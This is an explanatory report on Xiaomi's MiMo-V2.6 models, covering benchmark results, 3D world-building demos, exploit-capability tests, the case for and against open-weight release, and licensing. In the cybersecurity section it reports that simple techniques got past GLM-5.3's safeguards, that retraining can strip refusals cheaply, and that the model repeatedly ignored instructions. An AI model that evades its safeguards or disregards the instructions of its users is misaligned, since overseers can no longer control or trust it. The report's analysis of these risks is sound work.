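Most benchmarks specify the task exactly, which people often don't do in practice. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. In 56, the first request left out something the project turned out to need. About half of the useful requirements that users added later could have been worked out from the project itself.

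One example is an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to add a feature that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation got lost. An agent that does just what the owner asked will charge customers twice. A better agent reads the records first and makes sure each order is charged once.

Liu and colleagues call this ability outcome alignment and built a benchmark, TiGanEval, to measure it. The benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as designing a machine learning experiment. Each task has five requirements that a program can check. The user's first message covers at most two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none. The agent can discover the rest by reading files, replaying past events or running experiments.

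When the agent hands in its work, a program checks all five requirements. If one fails, GPT-5.6 Terra, playing the user, describes a problem that a real user would notice, such as a customer who paid twice. The agent can then try again, up to four times in all. For comparison, the same agent gets one try at each task with all five requirements written out.

The next table shows how often each model met all five requirements.

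| Model | Full instructions, one try | Partial instructions, first try | Partial instructions, up to four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MiMo-V2.6-Pro** | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| **MiMo-V2.6-Flash** | 82.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.8% | 4.7% | 28.1% |
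| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.9% | 3.1% | 23.4% |

Four small open-weight models also took part and completed no tasks with partial instructions.

Pro has the best results with partial instructions, but it leads DeepSeek by only two of the 64 tasks on the first try and one after four tries. This places Pro among the best open-weight models at working from partial instructions, but the lead is too small to establish which is first. The result is still poor in absolute terms, since Pro completed only 18 tasks on its first try, compared with 52 when it had full instructions.

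The two MiMo models differ more here than on almost any other coding or office test in Xiaomi's table. Flash completed one more task than Pro with full instructions, but with partial instructions it completed 6 fewer on the first try and 11 fewer after four tries. Flash can evidently do the tasks about as well as Pro when it knows what they require, but it is worse at working out the requirements.

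After the first try, Pro met 17.6% of the remaining unstated requirements before the user complained about them, the highest share of any model. Flash met 7.4%. But when the user did complain, Pro fixed only 46.5% of the reported problems on its next try, compared with 58.7% for DeepSeek and 56.0% for Kimi K3.

Research tasks were much harder than software tasks. On the first try with partial instructions, Pro completed 16 of the 40 software tasks but 2 of the 24 research tasks. A missing software requirement often causes a visible error when the agent runs the program, but an experiment without a proper control group can run without an error, so the agent has to notice the problem by reading.

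The test setup may partly explain the GPT models' low scores. Liu and colleagues used each model service's default settings, while Xiaomi set the closed models to maximum reasoning. All the models also used the same eight simple tools, which may suit some better than others. TiGanEval's software tasks are adapted from DeepSWE, where GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Pro. Sol trails Pro by 17 points in TiGanEval even with full instructions, which suggests that the setup lowered its score. The study included no Claude model, although Claude Opus 5 wrote the first versions of the tasks before people reviewed them.

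The wording of a request can also make a large difference. When Liu and colleagues, as a control, told the agents to do exactly what the user asked and nothing more, Pro's first-try success rate fell from 28.1% to 10.9%. Asking for a plan first didn't increase the number of tasks completed by any of the three models they tried it on, none of which was MiMo.

On these results, Flash suits a company with many well-described tasks whose results a program can check, such as bug fixes that come with tests or routine transfers of data between office programs. It is also cheaper than Pro and needs less than a third of the storage. Pro suits people who give short or vague requests, work on research projects, or need long command-line jobs done. Flash users can close much of the gap on such work by specifying what the finished result must do.

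### Other independent tests

Pro scored 45% on FrontierCode 1.1 at an average cost of $0.18 per task, the best result of any open-weight model at the time. FrontierCode tests whether models write acceptable code changes, and a later version is now part of the Intelligence Index. The Chinese technology site 快科技 reported the result on October 15, relaying Xiaomi's summary of results published by Artificial Analysis and the ranking site Arena.

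FrontierCode reflects what human developers want more closely than the criteria Xiaomi used to grade code quality in training. Pro's FrontierCode score can't show how much that grading helped, because no one has run the benchmark on a version of Pro trained without the grading.

Pro also ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena at that point, at about $0.11 per task. The ranking reflects whether the agent finished the user's work and how the user responded, so it is the closest thing to a large collection of user reports. Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Pro there by early November.

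Two other rankings are consistent with these results but are weaker evidence. ITBear's *开源大模型格局重塑！小米 MiMo-V2.6-Pro 强势杀回 Code Arena 前十，性能直逼国际第一梯队* (2026), a promotional article, reported that Pro returned to the top ten of Code Arena in September. 新智元 reported that Pro ranked fourth for websites on Design Arena, ahead of Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Pro did less well at finding mistakes in mathematical work. The developers of K2-Horizon, a competing family of open models, tested this with MathErrataBench, which contains 717 known issues in theorems, written claims and algorithms. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives these results:

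| Model | Share of all issues found | Share of the 47 serious issues found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 77.4% | 95.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 89.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 48.8% | 68.1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 36.8% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33.5% | 57.4% |

Pro found 30 of the 47 serious issues, GLM-5.3 found 42 and GPT-6 Astra 45. The test came from a competitor, but the test's developers had no obvious reason to favor GLM-5.3 or Kimi over MiMo. They ran the downloadable weights on their own servers, whereas Liu and colleagues used the models through online services. If the download lacks the final distillation stage, the version on Xiaomi's service could do somewhat better or worse.

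Pro came closest to GLM-5.3 on algorithms, finding 25 of 75 issues against GLM-5.3's 28. It was furthest behind on formal results such as theorems, with 41.0% against 57.1%. That gap is consistent with Pro's reinforcement learning tasks, which were mostly coding and had no separate share for mathematics. GLM-5.3 is the better open-weight choice for checking proofs, even though Pro scored higher on the Intelligence Index in September.

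## Playable 3D worlds made by several agents

When Xiaomi released V2.6, it also showed 3D worlds that the model had built and that a person could explore like a video game. Xiaomi calls the demonstration "Vibe World" (Mehta, 2026, *Move over, Claude and ChatGPT*). The name presumably comes from "vibe coding", programming by telling an AI what you want. The user supplies a text description, a picture or a video. According to Franzen, several agents then build the scene, program the interaction, inspect the rendered result and keep refining it.

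The worlds look impressive, but Xiaomi chose which ones to show. There is much better evidence that Pro can design good websites than that it can reliably build games.

### How a world comes together

MiMo outputs only text, so it writes code, which a game engine or web browser runs to draw the world.

Part of the code describes the scene. A wall, for example, is a box with a size, a position and a color. The rest is the interaction logic, which runs many times a second to read the player's key presses, move the player and check for collisions.

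It is unclear how many agents Xiaomi used or how they divided the work. *MiMo-V2.6* describes training software in which one attempt can include several agents, each with its own conversation history, so the agents are most likely copies of the same model with different instructions. An agent that builds houses then doesn't need the code for the controls in its context. But the agents have to agree on basics such as units. If one measures in meters and another in centimeters, the player could end up 100 times too tall.

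An agent can inspect the result by running the program and taking a screenshot, which the image encoder turns into tokens. A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes about 2,000 tokens at full resolution, so 100 of them would use only a fifth of the context window. If a roof is missing or a tower floats above the ground, the agent changes the code and takes another screenshot.

Other faults don't show up in a still picture. If a player falls at 20 meters per second and the program checks for collisions 60 times a second, the player moves 33 centimeters between checks. If the floor is 20 centimeters thick, the player can be above it at one check and below it at the next, and so fall through. An agent would have to play the game, or at least simulate a fall, to find this. It could then make the floor thicker or have the program check for collisions more often.

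Some other AI systems generate an interactive world as video, producing each new frame in response to what the player does. They can show scenes that would be hard to build from shapes, but the model has to keep running for as long as someone plays. With Xiaomi's approach, the model only has to run until the code is finished, and the player's own computer can then draw every frame. A programmer can also edit the code, for example to change the height of a jump. A house stays the same when the player comes back to it, because its description is still in the program.

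### The old city and other examples

新智元 describes one world as an old Middle Eastern city with pyramids and minarets on the horizon. Sand-colored houses with wooden scaffolding and uneven roofs fill the foreground, and the colors and building styles match throughout. Mehta's article promises a clone of the adventure game *Prince of Persia*, which may be the same world.

新智元 credits the model with planning how the scene fits together, reusing parts and keeping the program fast. If a thousand houses in a city are copies of ten designs, varied in size, color and angle, the model has to describe only ten buildings in detail, and the graphics hardware has much less to store.

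The article also says that the picture moves smoothly and that objects don't pass through each other. Its evidence is an animated image only 550 pixels wide, which shows the colors and general layout but not how smoothly the game runs or whether a player can get stuck in a wall. The article doesn't describe any goals, opponents or levels, so the city may be closer to a place to walk around in than a complete game.

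Xiaomi also showed a pickup truck that MiMo built in Blender, a 3D modeling program. The truck has separate wheel spokes, chassis rails and cargo-bed panels, which MiMo made by writing instructions for their shapes. Instructions for a six-spoke wheel, for instance, only need to describe one spoke and copy it five times, turning each copy a further 60 degrees.

Mehta also mentions music and the control of a Franka Panda robot arm using several cameras. Dotson calls the robotics part of the announcement "embodied simulation", so the arm was probably simulated.

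### Training on visual tasks

The visual tasks in the main reinforcement learning run included games and 3D scenes, along with websites, interactive applications, slides, drawings, videos and Figma designs. Visual tasks made up 13% of the total, or about 98,000 attempts for each model over 30 steps. Xiaomi doesn't say how many of these involved 3D. The company covered long game projects separately, in the later distillation stage.

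In open-ended design tasks, a grader checks each result against fixed criteria, including a sound layout and a basic standard of appearance, and then compares the 16 rendered results for the same request. Xiaomi refined the criteria until they were stable before adding the comparison.

The comparison is useful when all 16 attempts meet the fixed criteria. Suppose the task is a website for a bakery, and every attempt produces a working page. The grader finds three pages clearly better than the rest and three clearly worse. If the better ones get a reward of 1, the worse ones 0 and the other ten 0.5, the average is 0.5. The three best pages then have an advantage of +0.5 and the three worst −0.5, while the ten in the middle have no effect. (Xiaomi hasn't published its actual reward values.)

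Because the comparison is relative, the standard rises as the model improves, and the model also learns the grader's preferences. If the grader rates large headlines and desert colors highly, training will produce more of them, whether or not users like them.

In replication tasks, the reward comes mainly from measured similarity to the target, such as matching pixels, but a language model also judges the overall look. Pixel comparison alone can score a blank page above a nearly perfect copy. If black text covers 5% of a white page, a blank page matches it on 95% of the pixels. An otherwise perfect copy that sits slightly too low may match on only about 90%, because its text covers the wrong pixels and leaves the right ones white.

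A single picture shows a 3D scene from only one side, so a row of flat house fronts could score as well as a real street. A grader would need pictures from several angles to tell the two apart, and Xiaomi doesn't say whether it used more than one.

Attempts with several agents are also harder to reward fairly, because the agents normally share one reward for everything they write. If the controls don't work, the agent that built a beautiful city is penalized along with the agent that programmed the controls. When a rule detects a serious fault in one agent's work, Xiaomi's software can prevent this by stopping the attempt and leaving the other agents' work out of the update. Xiaomi doesn't say how many visual tasks used more than one agent.

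### Xiaomi's own visual test

Xiaomi measured the results of this training with MiMo Visual Coding, an internal benchmark that covers both open-ended design and replication:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.4 |
| **MiMo-V2.6-Pro** | 72.3 |
| **MiMo-V2.6-Flash** | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 |

Only 4.3 points separate the five models. Xiaomi doesn't give the number of tasks, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is chance. If there were 200 pass-or-fail tasks, each score would have a margin of error of about 6 points. The safest reading is that the five models are about equally good on this test and Flash is a reasonable choice for such work.

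Xiaomi names two kinds of task in the benchmark, building websites to order and turning reference images into code, and the training used the same two. Xiaomi also tracked the benchmark scores throughout the run. The overlap and the tracking probably favor the MiMo models somewhat. The score is also weak evidence of how well a model builds 3D worlds, since a model could be excellent at both tasks and still build a game with broken controls.

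### Votes on Design Arena

Design Arena, a public ranking by the start-up Arcada Labs, gives evidence from outside Xiaomi. Its founders complain in Y Combinator's *Design Arena* entry that language models can pass bar exams but still put white text on a white background.

According to Sacra's *Design Arena* profile, a user describes a website, game or other design, and the platform sends the request to several models. The user then sees results from four randomly chosen models, without the models' names, and ranks the results by choosing between pairs. The platform combines these choices into a continuously updated ranking.

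新智元 reported these positions for V2.6-Pro on September 23:

| Category | Overall rank | Rank among open-weight models | Models it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, all designs | 8th | 3rd | Claude Opus 5 |
| Chat, websites | 4th | 2nd | Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Web apps built by agents | 6th | 2nd | Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |

The figures are second-hand, from an article that strongly favors Xiaomi, and they date from two days after the release. The ranks also don't show how far apart the models were. But the ranking is better evidence than Xiaomi's own test, because the voters didn't know which model they were judging and Xiaomi didn't choose the requests. The two broadly agree, and both put Pro ahead of Opus 5 and Fable 5. They disagree about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was slightly ahead of Pro on Xiaomi's test but behind it on Design Arena for websites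 and web apps.

Pro was not the top open-weight model in any of the three categories, even though it led the Intelligence Index at the time.

By August 2026 Design Arena also had separate categories for games and 3D, according to Sacra's *Arena.ai Low-Cost Design Expansion*. These categories would be the most relevant to Vibe World, but 新智元 gives no rank for either. Even a high rank would leave some doubt about whether a game still works after twenty minutes, since voters may prefer one that looks good in the first minute.

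### How reliable is the world-building?

A clip of a finished world doesn't show how many attempts failed. If the model produced a good world only once in ten tries, Xiaomi would still have an 88% chance of getting at least one from 20 tries. Results on other long tasks suggest that failures are common. Pro scored 26.5% on ProgramBench, for example, which requires rebuilding an entire program.

The time and cost are also uncertain. Mehta writes that Pro can produce such a game in "a few minutes" but gives no measurement. This is plausible for a first version. At the 134 tokens per second that Franzen reports, one agent could write about 40,000 tokens in five minutes, enough for a few thousand lines of code. This would cost less than four cents at Xiaomi's price. Several agents working at once could write more, but running the game, looking at screenshots, fixing faults and reading each other's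 work all add time. A polished world could easily take many times longer and cost many times more than the first version.

Human help could make just as much difference. Agents told only to "make an old desert city" have a much harder task than agents given two pages of instructions about streets, lighting and controls. Someone may also have played each version and told the agents what to fix, which would mean that the agents had missed those faults in their own inspection.

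Nobody outside Xiaomi appears to have published a repeat of the demonstration. The open weights make one possible, but a fair repeat would also need Xiaomi's original requests and the software that coordinated the agents. Xiaomi does offer customers the ability to divide work among several agents. IT之家 listed it as a feature in October, when Pro became available in the agent application WorkBuddy.

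Other developers are working on the same idea. 机器之心's *港科大（广州）联合腾讯AI平台部开源VibeWorlding，3D世界构建迎来Vibe Coding时刻？* (2026) introduces VibeWorlding, an open-source agent from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) and Tencent that builds 3D worlds. It came out in August, a month before Xiaomi's demonstration. This makes it more believable that agents can build such worlds, but it doesn't show how often MiMo succeeds.

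## Cybersecurity training and the risks of open weights

Cybersecurity tasks made up only 4% of the reinforcement learning run, or about 30,000 attempts for each model, but Xiaomi measured a large improvement in this field. MiMo-V2.6-Pro can reproduce most known software flaws from a precise description and can sometimes turn a flaw into a working attack. These abilities also help people who repair software, but anyone can download the model, and Xiaomi doesn't assess how people might misuse it in its technical report.

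### Reproducing known flaws

Each training task described a known flaw in a real program. The model had to produce an input, such as a damaged image file, that made the program fail because of that flaw. Software developers do the same thing when they receive a bug report, because it is hard to confirm a repair without reproducing the failure. *MiMo-V2.6* also calls producing such inputs a foundational skill for attackers.

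The flaws came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. It has detected tens of thousands of flaws that people have confirmed by hand, far more than Xiaomi could find for any other kind of security task.

A large program can crash in dozens of places, so a crash alone doesn't show that the model found the right flaw. Xiaomi checks each crash against the original error report, which records the type of error and the function (a named part of the program) where it occurred. An attempt passes only if both match. This is a simple text comparison, so it takes almost no compute and always gives the same result.

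Xiaomi considered two older kinds of check and rejected both. The first comes from CyberGym, a benchmark by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) with 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects. This check runs the model's input on two versions of the program, one from before the developers fixed the flaw and one from after, and accepts the input if only the older version crashes.

Suppose an image viewer has a flaw in the code that reads a picture's width. The before-and-after check can go wrong in two ways:

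| What the model's file does | Before-and-after check | Xiaomi's check |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers the width flaw, but the repair was incomplete, so the newer version crashes too | Fail | Pass |
| Triggers a different flaw in the color code, which the developers happened to fix at the same time | Pass | Fail |

Xiaomi's verdict is right in both cases. The alternative was to have a language model judge the inputs, but it could accept an input in one run and reject the same input in the next.

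Xiaomi's check can also be wrong, and the company gives no error rate for it. One flaw may crash a program in different functions depending on the input, and two flaws in the same function may cause the same type of error.

The tasks were also more clearly specified than CyberGym's. Xiaomi took each description from the error report, so each description named the exact type of error and the function involved. A language model wrote CyberGym's descriptions, and Xiaomi found that many were wrong or too vague. Xiaomi also let its model run the program, while CyberGym supplies only the source code.

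### Results on five security tests

Xiaomi reports these scores, with a dash where it gives none:

| Test | What the model has to do | V2.6-Pro | V2.6-Flash | V2.5-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws | 94.0 | 95.1 | 40.0 | – | – | – |
| MiMo Cyber Bench | Solve security tasks chosen by Xiaomi | 80.2 | 77.2 | 0.0 | – | – | – |
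| SEC Bench Pro | Reproduce complex flaws from bug reports | 66.3 | 47.5 | 17.7 | – | 79.1 | – |
| ExploitBench | Get through several stages of an attack | 47.9 | 25.3 | 16.6 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym | Turn a flaw into a working attack | 17.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 22.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 |

Pro's 94.0 on CyberGym isn't comparable with other developers' published scores, because Xiaomi first corrected the benchmark's faulty environments using its own method. If the corrections included the exact descriptions and the runnable program, they also made the test easier. CyberGym's vulnerabilities, like those in the training tasks, come from OSS-Fuzz, and Xiaomi's description of the training tasks doesn't mention excluding the ones that CyberGym uses. The rise from 40.0 to 94.0 is too large to dismiss, but it mainly shows that the model got much better at the task it had practiced.

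V2.5-Pro's score of zero on MiMo Cyber Bench is odd for a model that reproduced 40% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym. Xiaomi may have chosen tasks that the old model failed, or the old model may have had trouble with the test's format. Either would exaggerate the improvement.

Exploiting a flaw is harder than reproducing it. A crash shows only that the program has gone wrong, but an exploit, or working attack, has to make the program do what the attacker chose, despite the protections built into modern software. This usually takes several steps, all of which must succeed.

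Flash matches Pro on CyberGym, but on the exploitation tests it gets about half Pro's score on ExploitBench and a third on ExploitGym. As on other long tasks, a modest difference at each step could explain this gap. If an attack had five equally hard steps, a model that completed each one 71% of the time would finish 18% of attacks, and one that managed 57% would finish 6%. Those are roughly Pro's and Flash's ExploitGym scores. Flash also trails Pro by 19 points on SEC Bench Pro, so it has trouble with complex flaws even when it only has to reproduce them.

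Pro is well behind GPT-5.6 Sol on both exploitation tests. On ExploitGym it is only about four points behind Claude Opus 5, but closed models may refuse some security tasks, which would lower their scores.

Pro's ExploitGym score rose from near zero to 17.8, although the training tasks Xiaomi describes go no further than reproducing a flaw. Better general programming skills probably explain part of the gain. Xiaomi doesn't report a training run without the security tasks, so it is unclear whether omitting them would have made the model much less useful to attackers.

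### Safety testing

The technical report has no section on misuse, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It presents the exploitation scores as achievements and gives no capability level at which Xiaomi would have withheld the weights. The defenses against reward hacking target cheating, but a model can do a harmful task without cheating.

Xiaomi trained a separate safety specialist for V2.5-Pro, but its task list for V2.6's main run has no safety category. V2.6 may still have learned to refuse harmful requests at another stage. The security tasks could have weakened such refusals, because the model earns no reward when it declines to reproduce a flaw. Xiaomi could have checked this by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after the run.

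For an open-weight model, though, the refusal rate matters less than what the model can do once someone removes its safeguards. The best public evidence of this comes from tests of other Chinese models. The think tank CNAS (2026) assessed the security of systems from seven Chinese developers in June, but Xiaomi wasn't one of them. In July, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with results on ExploitBench.

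GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), has received the most attention. On September 17, a few days before V2.6 came out, the American institute CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then tested it for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of the model's ability to build attacks.

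According to Vonk's (2026) summary, *Open weights, no brakes*, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (about 12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%). Chance could easily explain that difference. These rates aren't comparable with Pro's score of 47.9 on the same benchmark, because Anthropic counted only complete exploits and Xiaomi's score probably includes credit for partial progress.

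Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from this comparison, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 capable. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

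Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. Its score matches that of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Xiaomi's table has no scores for GLM-5.3, so it doesn't show whether Pro is more or less dangerous than that model. The two scored similarly on the Intelligence Index, but that index doesn't test the ability to attack software. Until someone tests Pro's safeguards, it is reasonable to assume they are about as easy to remove as GLM-5.3's.

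### Arguments about open release

The case against releasing such models is that their developers have less control over misuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts and improve its safeguards, but users who download a model can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Vonk puts the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Only one person has to pay, because that person can then share the altered version.

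Xiaomi could also do nothing about the copies already in circulation if V2.6 turned out to be more dangerous than the company expected. The MIT license doesn't forbid any particular use.

Attackers cannot run Pro on an ordinary computer because it is too large, but they can rent servers. Flash is easier to run but much weaker at exploitation.

Defenders get the same tools as attackers. A small software project could use MiMo to reproduce the bug reports it receives, and a bank could run the model on its own machines to search its private code for flaws. V2.6 looks better suited to this than to attacks, since it reproduces flaws much more reliably than it exploits them. Fasano and colleagues criticize GLM-5.3's release but agree that its abilities can also help defenders.

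Selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. This shows how much defenders can gain, but it also supports giving them access before a wider release. Publishing the weights on the first day gives defenders no such head start.

Attackers and defenders with equal access to a model may not benefit equally, because fixes take time to reach users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with the web browser Firefox, whose security fixes become public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Defenders can shorten the delay, but not simply by using a model that is better at finding flaws.

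Supporters of open release also point out that stronger closed models exist. This matters only to the extent that attackers can misuse those models, and Anthropic's results suggest that this is harder than with GLM-5.3. A better argument for releasing V2.6 is that attackers already had GLM-5.3, a capable open-weight model, when Xiaomi published its own, so V2.6 probably added less risk than its scores alone suggest. But every later developer could make the same argument, even as the models became far more dangerous.

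There is also little evidence so far of serious harm from GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports Nathan Lambert's October 6 argument that the case for banning open models is weaker because, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. The lack of known attacks is a reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence that the model is safe, because a month is a short time and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

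### The House report of November 20

Two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report in November on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Garbarino chairs the Homeland Security Committee and Moolenaar the Select Committee on China. Their investigation began in April, and its main examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

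Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Airbnb, for example, runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer.

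In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to trace because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

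They also accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy those models' abilities. On cybersecurity, they cite attacks on South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also offers its models through its own service, so the attacker may not have needed to download the weights.

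The chairmen write that we can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry estimates the gap at six to seven months, which doesn't support their claim in general, although GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench only about five months later. It matters more whether half a year is long enough for defenders to prepare.

The report's 12 recommendations include an American program for open-weight models, a list of the AI components in each product, and systematic testing of Chinese models. The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

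Xiaomi was not one of the committees' leading examples. The foreword singles out Zhipu and DeepSeek, and the April announcement, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), listed DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Smalley's article doesn't mention Xiaomi either. The proposed restrictions would still affect V2.6 because they apply to Chinese models in general. A federal contractor might have to replace MiMo even if it ran the model entirely on its own machines.

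None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the report. He said that companies would always put low initial costs ahead of security and that China was counting on it.

The proposed limits on American use could reduce dependence on Chinese developers and the risk of hidden faults in important systems. They would do little to stop criminals, who could still download V2.6 or GLM-5.3. Faster security updates and better tools for defenders would help more against criminals, whichever country their models came from.

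## The license and the released training resources

Xiaomi's license lets people do almost anything with MiMo-V2.6-Pro and MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Xiaomi also released enough training material for an outside group to repeat its experiments with a small model, but not the main reinforcement learning run, mostly because it did not release the versions of Pro and Flash from before that run.

### What the MIT license allows

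The MIT license is a short text that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote for its software in the 1980s. It lets anyone use, copy, change, publish and sell the licensed material. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the copyright notice and the license text.

A software company could retrain Flash on legal documents, rename it and sell it to law firms as a closed product. The company wouldn't have to publish its changes and, as Franzen points out, it wouldn't owe Xiaomi anything. A hosting company that sells access to Pro through its own servers doesn't distribute copies, so even the notice requirement hardly affects it.

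The license also sets no limits on training other models with V2.6's output. Many developers of closed models forbid customers from using output to train competing models.

The main drawback for users is that the license excludes any warranty. If an agent running on Pro deletes a customer database, the company using the agent generally can't hold Xiaomi responsible. The license also doesn't mention patents, whereas Apache 2.0, another common license, explicitly grants patent rights.

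### Does the license cover everything?

Artificial Analysis also lists Pro's license as MIT. In the chapter of *MiMo-V2.6* that presents the tasks and the training software, Xiaomi calls them open-source but names no license.

MIT would be the obvious license for the training software, since Xiaomi used it for the previous generation of weights, as *v2.5 open sourced* announced, and for its coding harness, MiMo Code. Xiaomi told companies that they could build MiMo Code into their own tools without worrying about licensing constraints. Still, a company that wants to build a product on the training software should check the software's license file.

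Even an MIT label on the tasks wouldn't cover everything in them, because many of the coding tasks contain parts of other people's software, and Xiaomi can't change the licenses of those projects. Some open-source licenses, such as the GPL, require anyone who distributes a modified version to make its source code available, and that condition would still apply to a copy inside a training task. These licenses matter more to someone who republishes the tasks than to someone who only trains a model on them. The small model that Xiaomi released is a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, so Alibaba's terms also apply to it.

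The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has approved the MIT license, but a permissive license alone doesn't make a model open source under its separate definition for AI systems. That definition also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data, and Xiaomi describes V2.6's data only in broad categories.

### What is public and what is missing

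The table combines the technical report's list of released resources with the contents of Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection on Hugging Face on release day.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Weights of Pro, Flash and the 9-billion-parameter model | Public |
| Base models, from before the final training stages | Not listed |
| Pro and Flash as they were just before reinforcement learning | Not listed |
| Pre-training and mid-training data | Not released |
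| Training tasks with ways to check the results | About 7,000 released, plus about 1,000 for composing music |
| Reinforcement learning software and mini-harnesses | Released |
| Records of how training progressed | Released |
| MiMo-generated data used to train the small model | Not listed |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | Not listed |

When the European Open Source AI Index examined MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi had released the base model but no training code. With V2.6, it released training code but apparently no base model.

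The released tasks are a small part of what the main run needed. The last column of the table below shows how many of that run's steps each set could supply without repeating a task.

| Kind of task | Released | How the result is checked | Used per step in the main run | Steps supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3,000 | Running tests | 1,066 | 2.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 1,000 | Fixed rules | 63 | 16 |
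| Office work | 1,000 | A model judges the result against criteria | 188 | 5.3 |
| Web design | 2,000 | Visual grading | 204 | 9.8 |

The released coding tasks would run out during the third of the run's 30 steps. The whole run used 47,040 groups of attempts, so Xiaomi released about 15% of the run's tasks if it never repeated one, and a larger share if it did.

Xiaomi's 3,000 coding tasks are enough to be useful for training a small model. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,606 public coding tasks and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%. The quality of Xiaomi's tasks is a bigger concern than their number. If the Vals AI audit is right that two thirds of them leak the answer, only about 1,000 are sound as released.

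### The 9-billion-parameter model

Xiaomi intends MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B as a starting point for other researchers. The company made it by training Qwen3.5-9B to imitate MiMo's output in coding, office work, visual design and cybersecurity. This is the simpler kind of distillation, in which the student model copies finished examples.

The examples contained 77.4 billion tokens, but the model learned to produce only 27.2 billion of them, presumably the ones MiMo had written. The rest, such as file contents and tool output, served as context. By the usual estimate, this training took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth as many as Pro's pre-training.

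Xiaomi then used the released tasks to train the distilled model further by reinforcement learning. These are the results, in percent for the public tests:

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | After distillation | After reinforcement learning | Stage with the larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 | Reinforcement learning |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 | Distillation |
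| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 | Reinforcement learning |
| AutomationBench | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 | Distillation |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 25.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 | Distillation |
| OfficeQA Pro | 9.0 | 19.5 | 24.8 | Distillation |
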